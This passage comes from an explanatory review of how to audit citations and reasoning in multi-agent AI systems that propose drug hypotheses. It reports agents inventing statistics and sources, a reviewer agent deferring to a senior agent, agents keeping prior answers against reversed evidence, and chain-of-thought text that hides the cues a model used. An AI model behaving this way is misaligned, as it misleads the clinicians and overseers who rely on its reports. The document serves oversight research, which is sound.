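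| Opus 4.7, partial support accepted | 89.4% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1, full support required | 37.4% | 2% |

The last row shows how much partial support matters. A reviewer considering a laboratory test might accept a study of D in blood as partial support for the dose link and plan to measure D in the tissue. The lack of tissue data would be hard to accept for a trial in patients.

Errors in one report probably aren't independent, since the same model may have chosen all four citations. At a failure rate of 15.9% per citation, all four would pass in 84% of reports if they always failed together, and in about 36% (100% − 4 × 15.9%) if no two ever failed in the same report. The 50% estimate, which assumes independence, lies between these limits. A link can still be false even if its citation checks out.

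If each link has a second citation from an independent source, the chance that both of a link's citations fail is 0.159², or 2.5%. The chance that every link has at least one citation that passes then rises to 90%.

### Longer searches and weaker support

Language models cited sources that didn't support their claims before the current agents existed. *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (2025), by Kevin Wu and colleagues, describes SourceCheckup, an automated tool that compares statements in answers to medical questions with the sources cited for them. In a test of seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers lacked full support, depending on the model. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's individual statements were unsupported.

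*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on general research questions and separated three checks that readers often treat as one: whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the claim, and whether the page supports the facts in the claim. Software did the first check, and an AI judge did the other two. For the 11 commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. A clinician who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages has therefore learned little about whether those pages support the claims.

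Onweller and colleagues also varied how much a model could search by limiting its tool calls. With a limit of two, the cited pages supported 79% of GPT-5.4's cited claims, compared with 46% at a limit of 10 and 17% at 150. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell less, from 80% to 58%. At every limit, the links still worked and the pages were on topic. The researchers suggest that models match facts to sources less reliably as they gather more material.

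The exact percentages deserve some caution because the checker's developers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the AI judge's verdicts by hand. The software also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a model that cites once per paragraph can lose marks for sentences it never meant the source to cover. Longer answers may suffer more from this rule. Still, a drug-hypothesis system that makes hundreds of searches is in the range where these models did worst. A long bibliography is therefore a reason to check more claims. Systems that store the supporting passage as they read it, as in the sample log entry for D, should have less trouble keeping each claim with its evidence.

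### DrugClaw and the weighting of sources

A citation can support a claim and still come from a poor source. DrugClaw, a multi-agent system that answers questions about drugs, retrieves its evidence mainly through a fixed list of 57 tools connected to regulatory, research and other drug databases. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) specifies that each answer comes with a structured list of evidence.

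| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | FDA label for D |
| Locator | Section 12.3, pharmacokinetics |
| Kind of evidence | Regulatory record |
| Exact snippet | "Mean peak plasma concentration was 1.8 µM at 40 mg daily." |
| Claim supported | At 40 mg a day, D reaches 1.8 µM in blood plasma |
| Confidence | 0.9 |

This format saves the reviewer most of steps 1 to 3 because it already separates the claim and puts the passage beside it. The system's own confidence score shouldn't replace comparing the claim with the passage. The format has no field for evidence against the claim, so the fact that 97% of D binds to plasma proteins would need a separate item, which the agent might never create.

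DrugAudit, the benchmark that accompanies the system, contains 3,772 questions built from drug databases. One of its measures, the primary-source rate, weights each citation by its source.

| Weight | Type of source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Regulatory or peer-reviewed primary source | FDA labels, the FDA's database of side-effect reports, ChEMBL, PubMed |
| 0.7 | Curated knowledge base | DrugBank, Open Targets, PharmGKB |
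| 0.5 | Secondary aggregator | DrugCentral, SIDER, LiverTox |

The score for an answer is the average weight of its citations. Suppose the report on D cites ChEMBL for the binding link, Open Targets for the disease link, a PubMed paper for the animal link and DrugCentral for the dose link. Its score is

(1.0 + 0.7 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.80.

Replacing the DrugCentral page with the FDA label it relies on would raise the score to 0.925. That would be a real improvement, since the label is closer to the original data. But the weights depend only on which database is cited. A review article in PubMed gets 1.0, and so would the eye study in the vaccine example. ChEMBL also gets 1.0, although much of it consists of measurements that curators copied from papers, so a reviewer who wants the original record still has to find the paper. The average excludes sources outside the scheme, so adding a blog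 post would leave the original score of 0.80 unchanged.

DrugClaw scored 0.918 on this measure. The next-best system, GPT-5-mini alone, without DrugClaw's tools, scored 0.817. A model can evidently score high by naming respected databases. DrugClaw's lead was larger on answer correctness, where an AI judge gave it 0.685 out of 1 and the best competitor 0.461.

The benchmark's "faithfulness" score, on which DrugClaw reached 0.887, is a weaker part of the evaluation. A citation passes if it comes from the expected database or if its snippet shares two meaningful words with the reference. A snippet from the wrong section of D's label could pass, so the score can't replace step 4.

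The judges also returned no usable verdict on 47% to 50% of answers from DrugClaw's graph mode, which builds a graph of claims and evidence before answering. Wang and colleagues left these answers out of the main results. When they counted the answers as wrong, graph mode's combined score for answers and citations fell from 0.632 to 0.504 with Llama-3.1 as judge, just below GPT-5 alone at 0.513. DrugClaw's simpler linear mode still led, at 0.548.

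No clinician has audited the benchmark. A language model wrote the questions from database rows, and an automated check passed 95.2% of them. Wang and colleagues propose a clinician audit of the 383 questions that draw on several databases, where expert judgement would add the most. Until that happens, the results are good evidence that DrugClaw retrieves facts from databases, but weaker evidence that a clinician would accept its answers.

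Reviewers should also look for signs that a system left its approved sources. DrugClaw's graph mode searched the open web when it could not find enough evidence, which happened on 23.7% of the DrugAudit questions. On those questions, 20% of answers cited the expected source or an original source behind it, compared with 49% on the rest. Those questions were probably harder, so the web search may not have caused the difference. If the system labeled each claim that came from the web search, reviewers would know which claims to check first.

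### Well-sourced answers with poor reasoning

Restricting a system to verified sources can reduce invented evidence without improving its reasoning. In *DeepRoot*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a multi-agent system that turns the *Shen Nong Ben Cao Jing*, a classical Chinese text on medicines, into a knowledge graph. The graph links each traditional remedy to its chemical compounds, the proteins they act on and modern diseases. The agents verify these links against biomedical databases.

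The researchers then compared several ways of assessing whether a remedy plausibly treats a condition. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers on 30 such claims and flagged those containing evidence it judged to be invented.

| Method | Answers flagged for hallucinated evidence |
|---|---|
| Knowledge graph alone, no language model | 0% |
| Knowledge graph and language model (three models) | 7–10% |
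| Passages from the text and language model | 13% |
| Language model with tools to query the databases | 87% |

The graph alone can't invent evidence because it only scores paths that already exist, but its reasoning was rated the least coherent, at 2.69 out of 5. The combination of graph and model scored higher for reasoning but included some invented evidence.

The 87% is surprising because that model could query several of the databases that DeepRoot used to build its graph. The grading may partly explain it. Ma and colleagues left Biomni, a biomedical agent, out of this comparison because it could retrieve recent papers that the judge did not know about. The judge might also flag real findings from a model that searches PubMed because it does not recognise them. The experiment supports the idea that good sourcing and good reasoning do not always go together, but with one AI judge and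 30 claims, it does not establish how often tool-using models invent evidence.

Gaps in the graph can also give a plausible candidate a low score. In one case, the language model identified the breakdown products of certain compounds as the forms active in the body. The graph did not contain those products, so it had no complete path to the disease, and DeepRoot gave the remedy a low score despite the plausible biology. When a candidate is rejected for lack of evidence, a reviewer should check whether the evidence is missing from the literature or only from the graph.

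DeepRoot includes a simple check that any system could adopt. When an agent quotes a passage to show that the old text recommends a remedy for a condition, a program searches the text for the quotation, ignoring differences in spacing. If the words aren't there, the program sets aside the link between remedy and condition and records the reason. Quotations typically failed because a model had shortened them with an ellipsis. The search takes very little computation and catches altered or invented quotations, but a person or another model still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

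### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, produces far more material than one person can read. In an average run, its agents read 1,500 papers and execute 42,000 lines of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) write in *Kosmos* that every statement in the system's reports cites either a paper or a notebook, a file that holds code together with its output.

Scientists in the relevant fields evaluated the accuracy of 102 statements from three reports. They reanalysed the data for some statements, searched the literature for others, and judged whether interpretations followed from the results. They found 79.4% of the statements accurate. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the 95% confidence intervals use Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

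| Type of statement | Accurate | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The interval of 71% to 86% accounts for chance in the selection of statements but not for differences between reports. The three reports that the developers considered representative may not resemble the one a reviewer has to check.

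Each type of statement failed in a different way. In one data analysis, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains, but the evaluator found that it had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. In a literature statement, Kosmos claimed that carnosine, a small molecule found in the brain, has a specialised role at the cell membrane. The evaluator agreed that carnosine binds metals, as the statement implied, but pointed out that carnosine dissolves in water and found little support for the rest of the statement.

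One interpretation described a change in membrane fats as protective. The proportion was 0.300 in warm mice and 0.310 in cooled mice, with untreated mice in between, and the evaluator doubted that such a small difference meant anything. Catching this error takes someone who knows what size of effect would matter, because the numbers were right and opening the cited notebook would not have exposed it.

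The rate for interpretations may overstate Kosmos's accuracy, because evaluators were instructed to assume that the underlying results were correct. An interpretation that follows logically from a mistaken analysis could still pass. Outside researchers have since tested whole Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology, which is a more direct test of its interpretations.

The audit also did not measure whether the cited sources supported the statements. Evaluators never saw the code or papers behind the statements and were instructed not to open the report's links. They might have confirmed a statement using a different paper, even if the paper Kosmos cited was about something else. In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) describe the reports as "fully auditable" because every conclusion leads back to code or a passage. The reports can be traceable in this way even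 if many of their citations would fail step 4.

Rodriques and Hinks write that 79.4% of the system's conclusions are accurate. That figure covers all statements, more than half of which describe data analyses. A clinician who acts on a report usually relies on its interpretations, for which the accuracy figure is 58%.

Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and significant. A typical report contains three or four accounts of discoveries, each with about 25 claims. At the overall accuracy rate, about five of the claims in each account would be wrong, and the chance that all 25 are right would be about 0.3% if errors were independent.

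### How many claims to check

Few reviewers can check every claim in a long report. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper, so reading 30 cited papers would take a full working day. The claims that the hypothesis depends on still need a complete check. For D, these are the four links and any claim about safety. Reviewers can check a random sample of the rest.

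Suppose a reviewer checks 30 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. With an error rate of 10%, it would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The highest error rate that would still produce an error-free sample at least 5% of the time is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of claims checked gives a quick approximation of this rate, in this case 3/30, or 10%.

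| Claims checked, no errors found | Error rates up to this remain plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

These figures are for a reviewer who recognises every error and a report with many more claims than the sample. If the reviewer misses half of the errors, a clean sample of 30 is compatible with an error rate of about 19%. If the report has only 40 claims, checking 30 leaves only ten unchecked.

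The claims to check have to be chosen at random. People tend to check the claims at the beginning of a report or those with links that are easiest to follow, so it is better to number the claims and select them with a random number generator. The Kosmos results suggest sampling interpretations separately, because a sample of mostly data analyses could contain few errors even if many of the interpretations were wrong.

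In very large projects, even a low error rate leaves many errors. If a reviewer checked 300 of the Virtual Biotech's 55,984 trial annotations and found every one correct, the error rate could still plausibly be 1%, or about 560 trials. Random errors would probably change the 40% figure for moving from Phase I to Phase II very little, but the same number of errors could change it more if agents tended to mark trials as successful when the drug targeted a cell-type-specific gene. The reviewer should therefore draw separate samples from the trials of those drugs and from the other trials.

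## Finding which agent introduced an error

A reviewer can find that a claim is wrong by comparing it with its source, but any agent from the one that opened the source to the one that wrote the report may have introduced the error. Each agent shortens what it receives before passing it on, so a report can be wrong even if an agent read every source correctly.

The animal link for drug D rests on Study R, a hypothetical study in which researchers gave D to mice a week before triggering the disease. The treated mice developed less tissue damage. The agent that reads the study writes, "D, given before onset, reduced tissue damage in mice." Another agent merges this with notes on other studies and shortens it to "D reduced tissue damage in mice." The orchestrator then writes, "D is effective against the disease in mice," and cites Study R. A clinician would reasonably conclude that D helps animals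 that are already ill, which Study R did not test.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, observed this kind of drift in simulated companies staffed by AI agents. In one simulation, a finance manager personally leaned towards an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. Agents then summarised the meeting, updated the customer database and wrote to the customer. They usually dropped the qualification first and changed the facts later. The first summary misstated how certain the information was in 137 of 146 runs, but misstated the decision itself in only 3. The database entry, one step later, misstated the decision in 43 of 150 runs. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email was wrong about whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

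An agent can also separate citations from the claims they support. When it merges five notes into a paragraph, it may keep only two of the five citations, or put one at the end, where it seems to support every claim.

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding the agent that introduced an error. The method assumes that each agent's input is correct, and uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to judge only whether the agent passed that input on accurately and with its citations.

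1. Collect from the log everything the agent received and everything it wrote.
2. Take one sentence the agent wrote and copy out every passage in its inputs that supports the sentence. If the passages do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
3. Set aside any passages that arrived without a citation. If the remaining passages no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
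4. Find the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear with the sentence. If these no longer support it, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise, the sentence passes.

Suppose the orchestrator received three notes on the animal link: "D, given before onset, reduced tissue damage in mice (Study R)", "Deleting the gene for P protected mice (Study S)" and "D also protected rats", which had no citation. The orchestrator could then make any of the following errors.

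| Sentence in the report | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "D repaired existing tissue damage in mice (Study R)." | Hallucination | The note covers only treatment before onset |
| "D protected rats (Study R)." | Uncited input reliance | The only note about rats has no citation |
| "D, given before onset, reduced tissue damage in mice." | Uncited output | The orchestrator dropped the citation |
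| "D and deletion of the gene for P each protected mice (Study R)." | Insufficient citations | The gene finding comes from Study S |

A reviewer with the log can fix a dropped or incomplete citation in a minute, and the claim may still be true. The claim about rats takes longer because the reviewer has to find out where the earlier agent got it. The reviewer has to delete the claim about repaired damage.

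To trace an error in the final report, the method starts with the agent that wrote it. If the faulty sentence fails the test, the method attributes the error to that agent and stops. If the sentence passes, the method follows the supporting passages to the agents that wrote them and repeats the test, until it finds a passage that fails or reaches an original document.

The test is better at detecting additions than omissions. "D, given before onset, reduced tissue damage in mice" supports "D reduced tissue damage in mice", so the agent that dropped the timing would pass. The reviewer would instead blame the orchestrator for writing "effective against the disease", although it never received the timing. A reviewer who finds an exaggeration in the report should therefore also compare the notes behind it with their source. If an agent leaves out a study that contradicts the claim, there is no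 sentence to test.

### Where the errors began

Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three top-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard for AI research reports. In each system, searcher agents extract or summarise web pages, researcher agents write notes from these, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters. The test used 20 general research questions, with up to ten sentences per agent type for each question.

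| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracted snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, written summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Merging sources seems to be much riskier than copying from them or summarising them one at a time. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 3.8% of the sampled snippets it extracted, but in 62.0% of the sampled sentences from its summaries, which combine all the documents a query returned. MS-Agent's searcher summarises one document at a time and made mistakes in only 0.9% of sampled sentences, although it runs on GPT-5 nano, a small model. The model matters too, since TrajectoryKit's searcher had the same task and did much worse.

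In AI-Q, the method traced 84.7% of the errors in final reports to the orchestrator and only 14.8% to the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The order of the tests also contributes, because if the researcher invents a finding and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method records an error at the orchestrator and never tests the researcher. Fixing only the orchestrator might therefore leave some of the same sentences wrong.

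The type of error varied between systems. About 70% of the errors from AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the rest were hallucinations. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% involved citations, and some reports cited the reporter's internal notes by number, which readers could not look up. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of final-report errors were hallucinations, and the orchestrator repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because TrajectoryKit runs a small model at every stage, but they did not test this by swapping models.

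Some errors passed through several agents. In one chain, the researcher agent invented a specific claim, and the orchestrator made it more general but kept the citations. Such an error could be especially hard to notice in a report on D, because a general statement such as "animal studies support D" contains no number or detail that would look wrong to an expert.

Graduate students checked 50 of the AI-Q sentences by hand, with two students per sentence and a third to settle disagreements. The automated verdict matched theirs exactly in 76% of cases. That is accurate enough to find a system's weakest agent from a couple of hundred sentences, but a reviewer who wants to know where one claim about D went wrong should also read the inputs.

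The results may not apply directly to drug hypotheses, because none of these systems was built for them. The evaluation also excluded tables, where a report on D might well list doses and binding strengths.

### Two simple repairs

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q separately, with 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets from the pages those notes cited. The other added an instruction for the orchestrator not to use information without a citation.

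| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither repair noticeably affected report quality. Recall rose by about five points, but the standard errors were three to four points, so chance could explain some of the gain. With either repair, about 30% of claims still lacked full support.

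For drug hypotheses, passing on the snippets seems the better choice. If the orchestrator received the sentence from Study R about when treatment began, it could include the timing even if the researcher had left it out. The instruction is easy to add, but it would not restore a missing qualification. After the test's developers added the instruction, the researcher's share of final-report errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%. Some of that rise is due to the orchestrator making fewer errors, but the earlier tests may also have hidden some of the researcher's errors.

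### Mistakes in tool calls

Errors can also enter through a tool. In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, published in BioPharma Dive, Mukherjee (2026) reported on a chemistry agent that made a small mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, then carried on. The article raises the question of what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

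If the agent wrongly concluded that drug D was safe for the liver, the orchestrator might skip a search for liver injury, rank D above a safer rival and propose a higher dose. Each step would be reasonable given the answer before it. A reviewer who corrected only the sentence about the liver would leave the ranking and dose unchanged. With PROV relations in the log, the reviewer could find everything that needs to be redone.

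An agent can get such an answer wrong by looking up the wrong molecule. Software usually represents a molecule as a string of characters, and *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent may convert that string into other formats as it moves between tools. *DrugCoding* (2026) counted how often coding agents failed on drug-discovery tasks. On one benchmark, OpenAI's Codex failed 1,040 times, and in 611 of those failures the only problem was a wrong input to a tool. Wrong molecules or pairs of molecules affected 494 of Codex's actions, compared with 111 for DrugCoding, an agent built for this kind of work.

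*Crucible* (2026) tested 14 models on chemistry tasks and found that their most common failure when analysing results was giving the correct molecular formula but the wrong isomer, a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement. If an agent looked up an isomer of D and the database listed no liver problems for it, the report's claim would match the tool's output, so a language model comparing the two texts could easily miss the mistake.

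A program can store D's structure when the run begins and compare it with the molecule in every later tool call. It would need to compare structures rather than formulas, because isomers share a formula. It would also need to recognise D's salt forms to avoid false alarms. *Molecular LLM Agents* recommends that evaluations test whether a molecule keeps its identity as it passes between tools, in addition to testing the final answer.

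### What reviewer agents can catch

Many systems include agents that check other agents' work, and these catch some errors. In the discount simulation, wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 cases, and later steps stopped it from reaching the customer in 60 of them.

The errors a reviewer agent can catch depend on which documents it has. With only the draft, it could notice that the report gives two different doses for D, but it would need Study R to notice that the study tested prevention. In another simulation by Ma and colleagues, agents had to send a contract to a suitable reviewer. In 149 of 240 runs, they did not choose the reviewer with access to the policy documents needed to judge it.

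Reviewers can also defer to authority. In a simulated investigation, someone wrongly blamed an outside supplier for an incident. The reviewing agent publicly endorsed the claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, but in 20.0% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. The agent also opened fewer records when the vice-president made the claim. A drug pipeline could have the same problem if a senior agent announces before the review that D is the best candidate. Hiding the author's role from the reviewer would be a simple precaution.

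Agents built on the same model may also share errors. If a model learned from its training text that protein P drives the disease, an agent running on it may overstate the evidence for that link, and a reviewer agent running on the same model may miss the error. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that language models tend to favour their own outputs, so they use separate agents to make repairs and to review them.

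Missing the same errors could make a panel of reviewers much less effective. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 40% of errors. If they miss errors independently, only 0.4³, or about 6%, will get past all three. If they all miss the same ones, 40% will, the same as with a single reviewer. M-Reason requires all three of its reviewers to approve a report, but they run on one model, so their agreement is less reassuring than three independent approvals would be. Using models from different developers should help, although models trained on much of the same text may still share some mistakes.

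A reviewer agent's objections also need checking. Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent the records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a planted failure. The agent wrote its findings as free text in one condition and had to fill in a structured form in the other. The form covered the handoff where the failure arose, how it spread, what harm it did, which steps in the log were evidence of this, and how to repair the failure.

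| Format | Planted failures found | Findings | Findings whose citations led to real steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 43 of 44 | 87 | 42 (48%) |
| Structured form | 44 of 44 | 81 | 80 (99%) |

The form barely changed how many failures the auditor found, but it roughly doubled the share of findings that a person could look up. A finding can cite a real step and still be wrong. With the form, the auditor reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a planted failure. Some of these problems may have been real, because the auditor was free to report problems other than the planted ones, but a reviewer would still have to spend time on them.

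With the same form, DeepSeek V4 Pro also found all 44 planted failures, but Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18. A developer should therefore plant known errors in old runs, such as a changed dose for D, and count how many the reviewer agent finds before relying on its approval.

### Keeping disagreements visible

Testing the report's sentences cannot detect evidence that an agent left out, so the system also needs to preserve disagreements. *DrugAgent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, separates the summary of the evidence from the final decision. It assesses how strongly a drug acts on a target, which corresponds to D's binding link.

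Three agents work separately. One uses a machine-learning model to predict binding strength from the drug's structure and the protein's sequence, another searches a knowledge graph, and the third searches published papers. Each gives a label of weak, moderate or strong, with its reasons. A reasoning agent then describes where they agree, where they conflict and what is uncertain, without choosing an answer. After that, a decision step applies fixed rules. It takes the majority label if there is one and otherwise tries a tie-breaking rule. If the rules don't produce a label, it calls on a language model within set limits.

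Suppose the three agents disagree about D. The labels below use *DrugAgent*'s prediction cutoffs, where 0.1 µM or less is strong and more than 1 µM is weak. The last column uses the unbound D concentration of 0.054 µM estimated earlier from Studies K and L.

| Evidence | Concentration needed to block half of P's activity | Label | Available D compared with that amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning prediction | 0.05 µM | Strong | About equal |
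| Database entry for purified protein | 0.5 µM | Moderate | One-ninth |
| Published experiment in cells | 3 µM | Weak | About 1/56 |

If the report gives only the rating "moderate", the reviewer will conclude that D falls well short. But if the prediction is right, a tolerated dose might be just enough to block half of P's activity. If the experiment in cells is more accurate, D looks very unlikely to work. An expert who can see all three values can ask whether D enters cells poorly or the prediction is wrong, and can propose an experiment to find out.

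In the benchmark, such three-way conflicts occurred in 172 of 900 pairs of drugs and kinases, a large family of proteins. The system labelled 68% of these conflicts moderate. There are only three possible labels, so when all three agents disagree, exactly one must be right. The system chose the right label in 74 cases (43%), compared with 33% expected by chance. In these cases, "moderate" is often a compromise, so a reviewer shouldn't read it as a measurement.

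An AI judge rated the explanations as faithful to the agents' evidence in 98.8% of all 900 pairs, but the final label was right in only 39%, compared with 33% by chance. These figures support the developers' description of the system as a way to integrate evidence rather than a standalone predictor, because the written summary can describe the evidence accurately even when the label is wrong.

A majority can also be misleading. The machine-learning model was trained on BindingDB, a database of measured binding strengths, and the knowledge graph includes it too. If both agents rate D as strong because of the same BindingDB measurement, their two votes rest on one piece of evidence but would still outvote a separate experiment in the literature. The log should therefore identify the original measurement behind each vote.

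An agent without direct evidence can also distort the result. In a second test, the system judged whether 500 compounds block the androgen receptor, the protein through which testosterone acts. It was right 59% of the time when it always used the literature agent, and 67% when it left that agent out for compounds that no paper had covered together with the receptor. On the kinase pairs, the same change did not change overall accuracy. For D, "no direct evidence found" would be a more useful entry than a guess based on papers about similar drugs.

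Individual votes can also be less stable than the final answer. When the developers ran 100 kinase pairs three times, the final label stayed the same for 95 of them. In a repeated-run analysis of the literature agent, also on 100 kinase pairs, the agent's label stayed the same for only 70. A reviewer who reruns the system and gets the same verdict on D should still check whether the individual votes have changed.

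## Testing whether the evidence determined the prediction

The model may have favoured drug D from the start, and the agents may have collected the support afterwards. Even if every citation supports its claim and no agent distorted the evidence, the finished trail could look just like one from a system that weighed the evidence and might have chosen another drug.

The difference affects how much D's first place is worth. If the ranking followed from the evidence, the system has compared hundreds of candidates in a way no reviewer has time to repeat. If it didn't, first place only reflects the model's prior assumptions.

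### Why one run cannot settle the question

Zhang and Li use two agents that leave identical records to prove that a single run cannot reveal evidence grounding. Suppose both agents rank drug D first after a binding experiment finds that D blocks protein P. If the experiment had found that D does not block P, one agent would have dropped D and the other would have kept it. The logs don't show this difference because nobody ran that version. Anyone who judges the agents by their logs must therefore give both the same verdict and will be wrong about one of them.

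More detailed logging doesn't help, and the argument applies to human experts as much as to AI judges. The argument doesn't establish how common the stubborn kind of agent is, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Intact, withdrawn and reversed evidence

Zhang and Li took most of their questions from BAISBench, a benchmark built on single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. The PECAM1 question offers four genes as possible markers of endothelial cells. Its statistic is each gene's average activity in those cells minus its average in all other cells, and PECAM1 has the highest value. Zhang and Li then edited the data in three ways.

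| Evidence | Edit | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Shuffle the cells and genes and rename the samples | Still answer PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | Change the answer, or state that the data cannot decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a muscle gene | Answer PAX7 |

After each edit, the researchers recalculated the statistic to confirm that the data now supported the intended answer. The agents started every run in a new workspace without web access. During development, one agent detected a swap from a file name left inside a compressed file, so they rewrote every file, including the originals, with the same program.

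Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the probability that an agent gets the original question right and also responds to both changes:

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = c and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W)) and a(R) = c′ ]

Here a(E), a(W) and a(R) are the agent's answers with the original, withdrawn and reversed evidence. The original data support answer c, and the reversed data support c′. The term flag(W) means the agent says the withdrawn data do not support an answer.

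On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs with the original data gave the right answer. All 16 runs with the gene deleted still answered PECAM1, so the agent that noticed the missing gene and named it anyway was typical. Only three of these runs stated that the data could not decide the question. When the researchers swapped the two genes, five runs answered PAX7, as the altered data indicated, including the counterparts of those three. Accuracy was therefore 100%, but evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19%.

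### Results on 18 single-cell questions

The three Claude agents averaged 95% accuracy across all 18 questions when they had the data, and 83% when they had only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. The table also includes two GPT models and Biomni, a biomedical agent.

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
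|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | – | 67% | 39% |

Haiku was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from cases where it changed its answer once the evidence was gone but didn't mention that the evidence was missing. A stricter version of the measure also requires the agent to report the missing evidence, and every agent scored between 17% and 28% on it.

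In 35% of runs with withdrawn evidence, the Claude agents stated that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. The multiple-choice format encouraged this. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the agents chose it in 57% of runs with withdrawn evidence and never when the evidence was intact. A ranked list of drugs has the same weakness as the original format, since some drug always comes first. A system that generates drug hypotheses should be able to report that no candidate has enough support.

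AI judges did not catch the problem. The judges read a condensed log of each run and knew the benchmark's official answer. Given one run that followed the reversed evidence and one that didn't, Claude Opus 5.5 scored the run that followed the evidence higher only 12% of the time. When its instructions also required the agent's own analysis to support the answer, the figure rose to 83%. A reviewer agent that already expects D to win could make the same mistake, so it should be instructed to check whether the analysis supports D rather than whether D is a reasonable answer.

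To find out why agents ignored the data, the researchers replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. The table gives averages for the Claude agents.

| Measure | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy with the data barely changed, so the agents could analyse the data all along. When the gene names were familiar, the agents' prior knowledge seems to have competed with the data. Hiding names also removes other cues, so Zhang and Li treat prior knowledge as an important explanation but not necessarily the only one. Drug names could have a similar effect, because a model's training data contains far more about some drugs than others.

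The experiment is small. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions had an answer that a single statistic could decide, and the researchers excluded four of those because the data did not support the official answer. Most agents ran each version three times. Opus followed the reversed evidence in 59% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 80%. The questions also came from published studies, so the models may have memorized the findings. A model will have memorized less about a new pairing of drug and disease, although it may still have strong associations with the drug or its target.

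On four synthetic genetics problems, where prior knowledge offered little help, the Claude agents' answers changed with the data about as consistently as repeated runs agreed with each other. But Opus solved only 42% of the original problems and Haiku solved none, so an agent can base its answer on the evidence and still analyse it badly. None of the tasks involved ranking drugs.

### Written reasoning on medical questions

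The evidence trail usually includes the model's own step-by-step account of how it reached its answer, called a chain of thought. Researchers have doubted for several years that this text faithfully reflects the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models prompts with example multiple-choice questions whose right answer always had the same letter. On new questions, the models often picked that letter when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, found that models sometimes made errors in their written steps but still reached the right answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints into questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Even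 so, 14 of the 35 medical AI papers that Barez and colleagues examined relied on the chain of thought to explain how the model worked.

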